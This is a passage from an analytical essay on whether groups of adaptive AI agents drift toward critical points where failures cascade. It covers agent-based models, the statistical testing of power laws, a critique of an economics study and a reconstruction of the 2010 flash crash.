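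The condition fails if agents change their margins while a cascade is running. An agent might take over a failed competitor's customers and immediately run closer to its own limit to serve them. New load then arrives before the old load has gone, and separate avalanches merge. In the equations, when h/g = 0.2, the load is 0.2 above its critical value and a fifth of the system is failing at any time. According to Bonachela and Muñoz, any finite gap between the two speeds gives avalanches a characteristic size. Fast loading can therefore remove the power law from a record of failures without making the system safer.

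Human oversight raises the opposite problem, because it can push the system back more slowly than agents load it. If agents raise R by 0.01 a week and a new rule takes a year to come into force after the first serious failure, R rises by another 0.52 before the rule applies. The system then overshoots its critical point, unless failures reduce the load or operators step in sooner. Researchers could tell which case applies from logs of how often deployed agents change their own limits and how soon operators respond to failures.

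### A population of learners that tunes itself

In *Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System*, Lesmana, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a model called EvoSK in which every agent pursues a goal, unlike the grains in a sandpile. It is the closest model so far to the case at issue, a group of optimizing agents that reaches a critical point without anyone steering it there.

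The agents play a game based on the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, which physicists developed to study spin glasses, magnetic materials with random and conflicting interactions. In each round, each of 256 agents chooses an action σ, either +1 or −1. Each pair of agents has a fixed random coupling J, which is as likely to be positive as negative. With a positive coupling, both agents gain by choosing the same action, and with a negative one, both gain by choosing differently. Agent i's reward is

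Rᵢ = σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ σⱼ.

No set of choices can satisfy every pair. If X should match Y, and Y should match Z, but X and Z should differ, at least one of the three pairs is always unsatisfied. With 256 agents, there are very many such conflicts. There are also a huge number of arrangements in which no agent has a reason to change its choice but the group does poorly.

Each agent learns from experience. Let Qᵢ be agent i's running estimate of how much it gains by choosing +1. After each round,

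Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α) Qᵢ(t) + α Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ σⱼ(t),

where α is the weight of the latest round. The agent then chooses +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2Qᵢ/Tᵢ)). Tᵢ is the agent's temperature, which sets how often it tries the action that looks worse. With Q = 0.5, an agent at T = 1 does so 27% of the time, and an agent at T = 0.1 about once in 22,000 rounds.

At each step of EvoSK, the agent with the lowest estimated value for its current action drops out. A new agent with no experience and a random temperature between 0 and 2 takes its place. The whole population then plays two rounds before the next replacement. Within about 2,000 steps, the average temperature fell from 1 to about 0.13, although the rules don't include a preferred temperature.

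Lesmana and colleagues define an avalanche as a period in which the lowest fitness in the population stays well below its previous level. With α = 0.75, avalanche sizes followed a power law over nearly four powers of ten, with an exponent of 1.58. The middle half of their slope estimates ran from 1.44 to 1.68, which includes 3/2, the exponent of a critical branching process. But the exponent depends on how large a drop in fitness counts as the start of an avalanche, and they chose the threshold that gave the steadiest slope. At α = 0.5 the exponent was 1.85, and at 0.3 and 0.9 they found no consistent power law.

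The branching ratio is better evidence because the team both measured and calculated it. To measure it, they ran two copies of a population with the same random numbers, changed one agent's action in one copy, and counted how many actions differed between the copies as a result.

The calculation follows a small difference through the learning rule. If Qⱼ differs by δQⱼ between the copies, agent j's average action differs by χⱼ δQⱼ. The factor χⱼ = (1 − mⱼ²)/Tⱼ is the agent's sensitivity, and mⱼ is its average action. Sensitivity is close to zero for a cold agent with a clear preference. The changed action of agent j affects what agent i learns, so that

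δQᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α) δQᵢ(t) + α Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ χⱼ δQⱼ(t).

Each round therefore multiplies the list of differences by the same matrix. After many rounds, the differences grow or shrink by a constant factor per round. This factor is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, called the spectral radius. A disturbance shrinks by a tenth every round if the spectral radius is 0.9 and grows by a tenth if it is 1.1. The number of affected agents changes by the same factor, so the spectral radius is the branching ratio.

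The equality is approximate because sensitivities change as agents learn. In populations where every agent had the same fixed temperature, the measured R reached 1 at T = 0.304 and the calculated R at T = 0.28. Cascades therefore become critical at about the temperature above which learning no longer settles into a lasting arrangement. At lower temperatures, the population gets stuck in one of many mediocre arrangements.

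### Why selection leads towards the critical point

In a steady state, agents at each temperature must leave as often as they arrive. Hot agents often choose badly and soon drop out. A cold agent that has found a good position can stay for a very long time, and drops out only if enough other agents change their actions to make its choice a bad one.

Only large cascades can do this. A cascade of S changes typically shifts an agent's incentive by 2√(S/256). Four changes shift it by 0.25, but cancelling an average reward of about 1.45 would take about 135 changes, more than half the number of agents. Cascades of that size practically never occur well below R = 1, so cold agents accumulate.

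Well above R = 1, large cascades are common and put many cold agents in bad positions, but at every step some hot agent is doing even worse and drops out instead. Hot agents therefore leave faster than they arrive. Because they spread most of the disturbances, R falls as their number shrinks. A cold agent can become the worst off in the population only near R = 1, where cascades are large enough to dislodge it and hot agents are steady enough not to be doing worse.

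This argument shows where arrivals and departures can balance, but it does not fully show that the population moves to that point. Above the critical point, selection cools the population toward it. Below it, cold agents accumulate and should lower R further, moving the population away from the critical point. In the simulations, populations that started with average temperatures of about 1.7, 1 and 0.15 all reached R of about 0.95, but one that started at 0.03 stayed frozen, with R near 0.85, through 400,000 replacements. Lesmana and colleagues acknowledge that EvoSK differs in this way from the sandpile, which reaches its critical point from any starting condition.

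With 256 agents, the steady state is slightly subcritical. R rose from about 0.88 with 128 agents to about 1.01 with 2,048 or more, as expected for a self-organizing system as it grows.

### The price of staying away

The self-organized population also earned the highest collective reward, 1.455 per agent. When the researchers replaced a random agent instead of the worst one, the population did not organize itself and earned 0.849. They attribute the success to the range of cascade sizes. Small cascades improve the current arrangement, and rare large ones move the population to a different and sometimes better arrangement.

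If this holds more generally, a safety rule that keeps agents away from the critical point will make them perform worse, and their operators will have a reason to resist it. The loss could be small, however. A population in which every agent had a fixed temperature of 0.30 earned within 1% of what the self-organized one did. A designer could therefore get nearly all of the reward without evolution, although that population was also close to R = 1. The 256 agents earned their 1.455 at R between about 0.95 and 0.97, so the best performance did not require being exactly at the critical point.

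EvoSK also leaves out the main reason to avoid large cascades, which is the damage they can do. A cascade in the game rearranges choices and temporarily lowers some rewards, but it destroys nothing. If a large cascade shut down a hospital's computer system or bankrupted a supplier, the best value of R would be lower, by an amount that depends on the damage.

### How far the result carries over

Replacing the worst performer is a reasonable description of some AI deployments. A company may retire its least profitable trading program or its least successful customer-service agent, but it would probably substitute a copy of a better one rather than a random newcomer. Lesmana and colleagues tested this too. When they copied both the experience and the temperature of the fittest agent, the population still reached a similar state, with a reward of 1.446. This supports the result but casts some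 doubt on the explanation, which requires newcomers of every temperature.

The timing is less realistic, because EvoSK replaces exactly one agent in 256 after every three rounds of learning. A company that updates a model may replace thousands of identical agents overnight and then change nothing for a month. Such an update is a large shock to every copy at once, and the balance between arrivals and departures of different kinds of agent no longer applies.

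Every agent in EvoSK also interacts with every other. This is a fair approximation for a single market where everyone sees the same price, but not for a supply chain where each firm deals with a few dozen others. In a sparse network, as in the sandpile, a cascade often returns to places it has already affected, which can stop it early.

Symmetry may be the most important assumption. If X gains by matching Y, then Y gains equally by matching X, so an agent that improves its own position also tends to improve the group's. Many economic relationships are asymmetric. A trader who profits by predicting another's orders gains from the similarity, while the other trader loses from it. Bouchaud notes that large systems with such couplings generally oscillate endlessly or become chaotic. Selection might still bring them to some boundary, but the argument for EvoSK does not show that it would.

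### Agents near criticality in groups that are not

A developer can test one agent much more easily than a whole population. *Emergent Macro-Criticality from Micro-Critical Agents* (Bessone and Plantec, 2026) examines whether the state of the individual agents determines the state of the group. Its simulation places 256 agents at random on a square surface with opposite edges joined. Each agent can switch a light on or off and sees the lights of others within a certain distance. Each agent contains a network of 64 artificial neurons, in which every active neuron activates each of the others with a small probability p. The network is critical when p is 1/63, because an active neuron then activates one other on average.

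They varied p and the viewing distance to find the combinations whose avalanches of light most resembled those of a critical branching process. In the table, the branching ratio inside an agent is 63p.

| Viewing distance | Average number of visible neighbors | Branching ratio inside each agent | Exponent of group avalanche sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 3 | 1.23 | 1.69 |
| 50 | 6 | 1.08 | 1.74 |
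| 100 | 25 | 0.98 | 1.65 |

For the group to look critical, agents with few neighbors had to be supercritical internally, and those with many neighbors slightly subcritical. At a viewing distance below about 47, the group splits into separate clusters, so the avalanches in the first row have the right statistics but are only local. The exponents are also all above 3/2, which Bessone and Plantec suggest may come from the system's small size or the constraints of its layout.

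For AI agents, the result means that testing one agent cannot establish that a group is safe. Even if every disturbance dies out within each agent, disturbances can spread through the group if each agent can influence enough others. Slightly subcritical agents produced near-critical groups over the widest range of connectivity. The experiment is not evidence that groups organize themselves, because the researchers chose both p and the viewing distance.

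### AI systems that collapse below the critical point

Pieter van Rooyen (2026), in *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders*, models AI systems that consume their own output. Each task needs a check before a deadline. If the check comes too late, the system uses the unchecked result anyway, and this creates α further tasks on average (a different α from the one in EvoSK). Let ℓ be the work that arrives from outside and x the total work, both as shares of capacity. With a deadline of θ times the average checking time,

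x = ℓ + αx e^(−(1 − x)θ).

The exponential is the share of tasks that miss the deadline, and multiplying it by α gives the branching ratio. The table shows the solution for α = 0.5 and θ = 5 as outside work increases.

| Outside work | Total work | Tasks that miss the deadline | Branching ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 9% | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | 18% | 0.09 |
| 0.65 | 0.78 | 33% | 0.17 |
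| 0.66 | 1.32 | 100% | 0.50 |

The system collapses between the last two rows. Total work exceeds capacity, the backlog grows without limit, and nothing is checked in time. Yet the branching ratio is never close to 1, and the average cascade just before the collapse has only about 1.2 tasks. The branching ratio includes only the tasks that an unchecked result creates directly. It does not include the delay those tasks impose on everything else in the queue, which causes more tasks to miss their deadlines.

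Cascades of all sizes occur in this model only if α is close to 1 and almost no work comes from outside. Van Rooyen states that this is not self-organized criticality, because nothing in the system moves it towards those values, so someone would have to set them.

An experiment on a real computer gave similar results. A single program solved systems of equations at about 1,350 tasks a second, and every late task added new ones to its queue. In eight runs with α = 0.5 and θ = 8, the program collapsed when outside work reached between 69% and 80% of capacity. In the run van Rooyen describes in detail, it recovered only after outside work fell to about 16%, because it first had to clear a backlog of up to 18,000 tasks. With α = 0.92 and little outside work, cascade sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 1.49 up to a cutoff. Van Rooyen programmed the feedback into the queue, so the experiment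 confirms the consequences of such feedback but does not show how strong it is in deployed AI systems.

If operators of such a system slowly increased its workload, cleared the queue after each collapse and repeated the process, the system would repeatedly build up and collapse. It would have thinning margins and a strong push-back, but it would pass through its threshold instead of staying there.

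## Other explanations of large failures, and how to tell them apart

Van Rooyen's overloaded queue collapsed while its branching ratio was far below 1, so a large failure does not prove that a system was near a critical point. A power law in the sizes of a system's failures does not prove it either. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) lists many mechanisms that can produce a power law and suggests that power laws may be so common because "many roads lead to them".

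The explanation for a large failure affects what operators should do. Spare capacity can stop a cascade, but it does little against a faulty update that reaches every machine at once.

### A forest designed around expected fires

Optimization can produce a power law without a critical point. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* shows this with a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each cell is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one cell, and the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of cells that still hold a tree afterwards.

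If a forester plants at random, the yield rises with density until the trees connect across the grid. At this critical density, fires of all sizes occur. Beyond it, the yield falls because one spark can burn most of the forest. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can plant more densely and leave lines of empty cells as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle used an algorithm that added one tree at a time wherever it most improved the expected yield. The forest passed through the critical density with no sign of a transition and reached yields above 0.9. The sizes of its largest fires still followed a power law over a range of densities.

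To see where this power law comes from, suppose a strip of forest has three regions of 900 trees each, and the forester can divide the strip into at most 13 cells. Of every 91 sparks, 81 land in the first region, nine in the second and one in the third. The forester minimizes the expected loss by making the number of cells in each region proportional to the square root of the number of sparks that land there.

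| Region | Share of sparks | Cells | Trees lost in a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89% | 9 | 100 |
| Second | 9.9% | 3 | 300 |
| Third | 1.1% | 1 | 900 |

A fire three times as large is nine times as rare, as in a power law. But some fires grow large only because the forester placed few firebreaks where sparks were rare. This design lowers the average loss to 129 trees per fire, compared with 208 for 13 equal cells.

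This layout works badly if conditions change. If the sparks spread evenly over the three regions, the average loss rises to 433 trees, more than twice the loss with equal cells. A single gap in the firebreak between the second and third regions lets a fire burn 1,200 trees. In a randomly planted forest, neither where the sparks land nor small changes in the layout affect the distribution of fire sizes.

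*Re-inventing Willis* objects that a more general version of Carlson and Doyle's model produces its power law by assuming other power laws. The strip has a similar weakness, since its neat pattern depends on spark rates that fall ninefold from one region to the next. The fragility arises whenever a designer removes protection from places where trouble has been rare, even without that pattern.

AI agents that learn from past disruptions could distribute stock or computing capacity to guard against those disruptions, leaving the system vulnerable to other kinds. Developers could check for this by exposing a group of agents to an unfamiliar kind of disturbance in a simulation. Carlson and Doyle suggest a related test in which small parts of the system are rearranged or specialized parts are replaced with more random ones. If the system's behavior changes radically, its design is probably responsible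 for the large failures. Engineers usually address this by accepting a somewhat lower yield so that the system tolerates surprises better.

### Tipping points

A system with a tipping point can be in either of two stable states under the same conditions. In Bouchaud's restaurant, where customers prefer a full room, the room can be full or empty at any price between $10 and $20. Which it is depends on the room's history, an effect called hysteresis.

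Beliefs can tip in the same way. Bouchaud describes a model in which agents estimate the probability of an event that becomes more likely when they expect it, such as a good year for business. The agents learn from outcomes and forget old ones at a rate λ. Their average belief appears to settle, but occasionally it reverses suddenly. Reversals occur at a rate proportional to λe^(−A/λ), where A is a constant. With A = 1, halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 makes reversals about 300 times rarer. Agents with long memories can therefore look stable for a very long time, leaving almost no data on how they fail.

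Such a system should show many small fluctuations, a few near-total collapses and little in between. A sandpile, by contrast, also produces avalanches of intermediate size, and it starts to refill after each one without any change in how the grains arrive.

### Learners that overreact

Agents can also destabilize a system by responding too strongly to what they have just seen. Suppose many agents share a server, and x is its load as a share of capacity. In each round, the agents scale their requests up or down according to the spare capacity they saw in the previous one:

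x(t + 1) = r x(t) (1 − x(t)),

where r is the strength of their reaction.

| Strength of reaction (r) | Load in the long run |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | Settles at 60% |
| 3.2 | Alternates between 51% and 80% |
| 3.9 | Never settles, and moves between about 10% and 98% |

At r = 3.9, a load of 50% leads to 98%, 10%, 34%, 87%, 44% and 96% in the following rounds. This is chaos, irregular motion that follows from a fixed rule with no outside disturbance. Under the same rule, a load of exactly 74% would repeat every round, but the agents never stay there because they overshoot it each time they come close.

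Bouchaud reports similar behavior in more detailed models. In a simulated network of firms, production can fluctuate forever if firms react strongly to shortages and surpluses, even though the model has the same equilibrium as when production is stable. In the game EvoSK is based on, a long memory of past rewards helps agents learn, but agents that overreact to recent rewards fall into cycles or chaos.

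These swings are large but not heavy-tailed. On the server, loads above 90% occur every few rounds, and none exceeds 98%. Bouchaud notes that chaos far from a critical point need not produce power laws or long-lasting correlations. Slower or weaker reactions would end the swings on the server, but a self-organized critical system would return to its earlier state unless its loading changed.

### One cause and many failures

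In a common-cause failure, agents fail together without affecting one another. Suppose each of 1,000 agents fails on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, about ten fail on a typical day, and there are practically never more than 30 failures. If all 1,000 are copies of one model and receive the same input, they all fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. The average is still ten a day. The branching ratio is zero in both cases, because no failure triggers another.

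A shared stress can produce a power law even when agents never interact. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) describes an example, the coherent noise model, which researchers have applied to mass extinctions and earthquakes. Each agent has a threshold between 0 and 1. In every round, a random stress hits all agents at once, and those with thresholds below it fail and receive new random thresholds. A small share of the others also receive new thresholds.

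Agents with low thresholds fail often, so at any time most agents have high thresholds. If the stress follows an exponential distribution, the number of agents that a stress brings down grows exponentially with its strength over a wide range, while strong stresses become exponentially rarer. An event ten times as large therefore needs a stress about ten times as rare, and the share of events larger than S falls as 1/S. Large events also have aftershocks, because some of the agents that failed receive low new thresholds and soon fail again.

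An investigator can distinguish a common cause from a cascade by replaying the original input to each agent in isolation. If an agent still fails, the input alone was enough to cause the failure, but if it fails only when it also receives the outputs of failed agents, it was part of a cascade. The order of failures also helps, because a cascade takes time to spread along connections, while a common cause can make unconnected agents fail at the same time.

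Real incidents may combine a shared cause with a cascade. If a faulty update makes 50 agents fail directly, and each failure causes an average of 0.5 more (R = 0.5), the expected total is 100 failures. Cutting the links between agents would prevent 50 of them, but stopping the update would prevent all 100. Using a variety of models could reduce both the initial failures and their spread if the models do not share the same weakness.

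### Growth that produces giants

A failure may be large only because the system that failed was large. Suppose AI services start with 1,000 customers, double in size every year and have a 50% chance each year of an outage that ends the business. Half of them fail with 1,000 customers, a quarter with 2,000 and an eighth with 4,000. The share of outages that affect at least S customers falls as 1/S, even though no service's failure affects another. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes this mechanism, exponential growth that stops at a random time, as a possible explanation for the sizes of cities and incomes.

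Preferential attachment leads to a similar result. New customers choose a service with probability proportional to the number of customers it already has, so popular services grow fastest. The statistician Udny Yule proposed such a process in the 1920s to explain why a few biological genera contain very many species.

If growth rates vary randomly, repeated multiplication tends to produce a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. *Complex systems* (2016) notes that a log-normal distribution can be hard to tell from a power law, and that simple constraints on the growth can turn it into a power law. A minimum size for each service is one such constraint.

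In all these cases, an investigator could have predicted the size of the failure from the size of the part that failed. Limiting how many customers may depend on one service would prevent the largest outages. In a critical system, the size of the part that fails first is a poor predictor of how far the failure will spread.

### Testing for a power law

A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, but a straight line on those axes is weak evidence of a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew samples of 100 numbers from a power law, a log-normal distribution and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight.

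Fitting a line to the graph can also give the wrong exponent. When they drew 10,000 numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, line fits to histograms gave values between 1.2 and 1.5, and the error estimates gave no hint of a problem. They recommend maximum likelihood instead, which selects the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For n events of size xᵢ, all at or above a lower cutoff x_min, it is

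α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min).

If five outages affect 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 servers and the cutoff is 10, the natural logarithms of size divided by cutoff add up to 6.93, so the estimated exponent α is 1 + 5/6.93, or 1.72. The standard error is about (α − 1)/√n, or 0.32, so five outages are far too few to estimate the exponent well. Clauset and colleagues advise caution with fewer than about 50 events.

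The cutoff is necessary because most power laws hold only for large events. A cutoff that is too low includes events that do not follow the power law and distort the exponent, while one that is too high discards useful data. Clauset and colleagues try each possible cutoff, fit the exponent, measure the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions, and keep the cutoff that makes this gap smallest. In their tests, this worked well with about 1,000 or more events above the cutoff, far more than most records of serious failures contain.

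Even the best-fitting power law may fit the data poorly. A goodness-of-fit test checks this by generating thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fitting each one in the same way, and counting how many have a larger gap between data and fit than the real data. The power law is rejected if 10% or fewer do. A small data set can easily pass even if it doesn't follow a power law, as samples of 100 numbers from the log-normal and exponential distributions typically did. The last step is therefore a likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under the power law and under each alternative, and checks whether chance could explain the difference.

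Clauset and colleagues applied this procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had linked to power laws. Seventeen passed the test of fit, but only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* convincingly supported a power law. Of the 211 US blackouts, only 59 were above the minimum size used for the fit. The power law passed for these, but Clauset and colleagues could not rule out a log-normal or even an exponential distribution. The sizes of forest fires and earthquakes, two classic examples of self-organized criticality, did not fit a pure power law. A power law with a cutoff on the largest events fitted them better.

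Slightly subcritical systems and finite systems also have upper cutoffs, so a cutoff is not evidence against a nearby critical point. The choice of distribution matters most for events larger than any on record, because distributions that agree over the observed range can give very different probabilities beyond it.

### Evidence that is harder to imitate

Measuring R directly gives more information about how failures spread than the distribution of their sizes does. The best method is an experiment like that of Lesmana and colleagues, who changed one agent's action and counted the consequences. An analyst who estimates R from records alone can confuse a common cause with a cascade. If one signal makes 100 agents fail within a second, and the analyst attributes every failure except the first to an earlier one, the estimate is 99 triggered failures per 100, or R = 0.99, although the true value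 is zero because no failure triggered another. Estimates near 1 for financial markets, which come from a statistical method called the Hawkes model, are subject to this problem.

Sizes and durations provide another check, because at a critical point their exponents must match. In a critical branching process, the exponent is 3/2 for sizes and 2 for durations, counted in generations of triggered events. The average size of an avalanche also grows as the square of its duration. These numbers are linked by

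(duration exponent − 1) / (size exponent − 1) = (2 − 1) / (3/2 − 1) = 2,

which is the power in the growth of size with duration. Common-cause failures can have a power law of sizes, but there is no reason for them to satisfy this relation, because even the largest can be over in a single step.

In a critical system, the largest avalanches should also grow as more agents join, whereas in a subcritical system the cutoff stays the same. This test matters because a system can look critical when it is small. Early simulations of a widely used earthquake model indicated that it was critical, but *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* reports that later ones on much larger grids found little evidence of it. Differences between the thresholds of individual sites also tended to make the model subcritical, so arguments that treat all AI agents as alike may wrongly predict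 criticality. The size test cannot rule out a common cause, because a fault in a shared model also brings down more agents when more of them use it.

The most specific evidence for self-organized criticality would be a return to the critical point after a disturbance. In a simulation, operators could add or remove slack in a shared system and then let the agents keep adapting. If R returned to about 1 in both cases, the result would be hard to account for with the other explanations. It would not be enough to see margins shrink again after slack was added.

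### Avalanches or recessions?

*Sandpile Economics* (Vallarino, 2026) applies self-organized criticality to national economies. Its argument resembles the one about AI agents. Competition favors specialized, low-cost suppliers, alternatives disappear, and the economy drifts to a state where small disturbances spread widely. Vallarino measures the loss of alternatives by the curvature of the supply network, which is more negative where there are fewer ways around a broken link.

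Vallarino's study reports 5,253 cascades in 40 countries over 13 years, with sizes that follow a power law with an exponent of 1.62, close to the 1.5 of a critical branching process. But it defines a cascade as a set of sectors in one country whose output falls unusually sharply in the same year or the next, whether or not they trade with one another. If half of a country's 56 sectors shrank sharply in a recession, they would count as a cascade of 28 sectors even if they were all responding to the same rise in interest rates.

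The total of 5,253 cascades also looks too high. Forty countries and 13 years make 520 combinations, and the definition allows only one distinct set of shrinking sectors for each. Vallarino therefore seems to count the same set once for every sector that could have started it, which would give large sets more weight than small ones and make the tail look heavier. Cascade sizes can range only from 1 to 56, less than two powers of ten. Vallarino also compares the power law only with an exponential distribution, not with a log-normal one.

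Vallarino's main theorem assumes that the shocks to individual sectors already have a power-law tail and that cascades are subcritical, so the power law does not come from a critical point. With the average values that Vallarino reports, the formula for the exponent gives about 1.02, not the stated 1.83. A simulation produced 1.79, but its shocks were drawn from a power law whose parameter Vallarino had set to 1.83 using the same economic data.

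The curvature measurements are more useful. Average curvature fell from −21 in 2000 to −27 in 2014, which is consistent with a gradual loss of alternative suppliers. It fell faster after the 2008 financial crisis than before it. In a sandpile, by contrast, a large avalanche relieves the load. If curvature measures the load on an economy, these data suggest that safety margins eroded without the feedback that would hold the economy at a critical point.

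A better test would use the supply links in Vallarino's data. If contractions spread along those links, then after a supplier shrinks, its customers should shrink more than other sectors in the same country and year. A recession alone would not produce that difference unless it hit connected sectors hardest.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

More than one of these mechanisms can operate in the same system, so a test that supports one does not exclude the rest.

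| Explanation | Expected record of failures | Most informative test |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organized criticality | All sizes, up to a limit that grows with the system | R returns to about 1 after operators add or remove slack |
| Highly optimized tolerance | Heavy tail, with the largest losses where trouble was rare | An unfamiliar disturbance or a small design flaw greatly increases losses |
| Tipping point | Small fluctuations and rare, near-total collapses | The system stays down when the pressure eases slightly |
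| Overreacting learners | Recurring swings of limited size, often without a trigger | Weaker reactions or longer memory end the swings |
| Common-cause failure | Many failures at once, including among unconnected agents | Isolated agents still fail when they receive the same input |
| Preferential attachment or multiplicative growth | Heavy tail that matches the sizes of the parts | A limit on the size of each part removes the largest failures |

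## How trading algorithms deepened flash crashes

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell for 13 minutes and recovered over the next 23. The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed this flash crash in a joint report. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes that report at length and adds an analysis of records that identify the trading account behind every trade.

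The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
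| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini falls 5.1% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders remain for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
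| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back at its earlier price |

### Three feedback loops

The first feedback loop involved trading volume. High-frequency firms, which buy and sell within seconds and hold very little, were among the first buyers. They soon resold what they had bought, often to one another, and every resale counted as volume. As volume rose, the program sold faster.

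Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to k trades within the minute, including the first. The program then sells another 0.09k contracts, so this feedback loop has a branching ratio of R = 0.09k. If k is 5, R is 0.45 and the program sells about 1.8 times as fast as it would without the loop. If k is 11, R is about 1, and sales would keep accelerating until the program had nothing left to sell. Kirilenko and colleagues' 2014 draft of the same paper reports that volume per minute was nearly eight times as high during the crash as earlier in the day. If this loop had caused the entire increase, R would have been about 0.87. Others were also selling, so the true value was probably lower.

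The second loop came from limits on how many contracts buyers would hold. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading volume and holdings. They classed 16 as high-frequency traders, which together accounted for about a third of volume on the three days before the crash. As a group, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Their capacity to hold contracts until other buyers arrived was part of the market's safety margin, but the program sold about six times their combined maximum in 13 minutes.

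Once these firms neared their limits, they would buy more only at much lower prices. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier. Each sale used up some of the remaining buy orders, so the next sale moved the price further. The falling price also gave other buyers a reason to withdraw.

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the selling to shares by buying cheap E-minis and selling individual shares or funds that track the S&P 500. This helped the futures market but lowered share prices, which set off the third loop. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a chosen level. With few buyers, each sale could push the price low enough to trigger the next order.

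### Five seconds without trading

The exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini when further stop-loss orders threatened to push its price down too far. For five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but not trade. The pause interrupted the first two loops, because there were no resales to speed up the program and no falling prices to scare off buyers. Trading then restarted with an auction that matched the waiting orders.

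The E-mini recovered even though the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than it had sold during the fall. The amount of selling cannot by itself explain how far the price fell, and the return of the buyers must have mattered a great deal. It is less certain that the pause brought them back, since the price may already have been low enough to attract them. The pause applied only to the E-mini. In individual shares, the third loop continued, with trades at absurd prices until about 3:00.

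### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, rejected the emphasis on the fund's program, noting that its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. But these percentages understate the program's role, because a contract that passes through ten firms counts ten times in the volume.

Net selling is a better measure. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, while prices fell, investors reducing their positions sold 33,944 more contracts than investors building positions bought. That is close to the 35,000 the program sold. Without the program, the two groups would have been nearly in balance if everyone else had traded the same way.

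*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) summarizes a different account from the market data company Nanex. Nanex blamed a flood of quotes and delays in the New York Stock Exchange's price feed, and argued that the program waited for buyers instead of forcing its sales on the market. Later research that Kirilenko and colleagues cite found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best available price. That contradicts Nanex's description of the program, but delayed prices could still have made the crash worse.

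Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether high-frequency traders changed their behavior during the crash. For each second t, they related the change in the group's holdings y to its earlier holdings and to changes in the price p over the last 20 seconds:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t − 1) + δy(t − 1) + Σᵢ βᵢΔp(t − i) + ε(t).

The coefficients α, φ, δ and βᵢ describe the group's usual pattern, and ε is the part that the pattern does not explain. The team estimated the coefficients from the three previous days and checked whether they differed while prices were falling. Only one coefficient changed significantly for the high-frequency traders, and a joint test showed no significant change overall, but the market makers' pattern did change.

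The high-frequency traders seem to have traded on Thursday much as they had from Monday to Wednesday, when their trading caused no crash. Testing their programs one at a time on an ordinary day would not have revealed the danger. The crash also didn't require programs that learn, since the fund's program followed a fixed rule, as did most trading algorithms at the time.

It is harder to establish whether high-frequency traders made the crash worse. They tended to sell just before a price fell. On the three ordinary days, they made 34% of all sales to waiting buyers, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold this way before the best available price dropped. In the 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that this habit had "exacerbated" the crash. In the final version, they note that the high-frequency traders' sale of 2,000 contracts coincided with further price falls, but they avoid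 causal claims because prices and traders' holdings affect each other. They could not measure directly how much this kind of trading cost the market makers, because the CFTC had closed academic access to the data.

In 2015, US prosecutors charged the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao with spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them so that supply or demand looks larger than it is. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count each of spoofing and wire fraud, and admitted using an automated program from at least January 2009 to at least April 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported that the charges included contributing to the 2010 flash crash. When a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash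 crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that the bogus trades "may have contributed" to it.

Sarao's spoofing is compatible with the official account, since his false sell orders could have persuaded some buyers to withdraw before the fund's program reached them. But he used his spoofing program for about five years, and the market crashed on this scale only once in that time, so spoofing cannot have been enough on its own to cause the crash. His guilty plea does not establish how much it contributed.

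### Other crashes and their causes

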